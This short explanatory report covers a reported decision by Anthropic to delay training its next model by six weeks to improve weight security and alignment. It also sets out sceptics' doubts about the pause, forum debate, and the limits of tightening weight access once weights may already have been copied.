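On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons he gave were to improve weight security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. Nolan reported that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to security and safety work.

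*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as saying that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He can speak only for incidents that Anthropic knew about, so his statement could be honest even if somebody had copied the company's weights without being detected.

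*Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported that sceptics accuse Anthropic of hiding monopolistic ambitions behind talk of safety. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had simply finished one round of training and would spend the time on later stages of the same models. Others replied that moving so many researchers was costly, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing Anthropic's training schedule. The company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so the delay did not frighten investors.

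Six weeks is also short compared with the early estimate of five years to reach level 5. That may be enough time to reduce the number of people who can read the weights, or to tighten limits on outgoing data. Neither step would protect weights that a thief had already copied.
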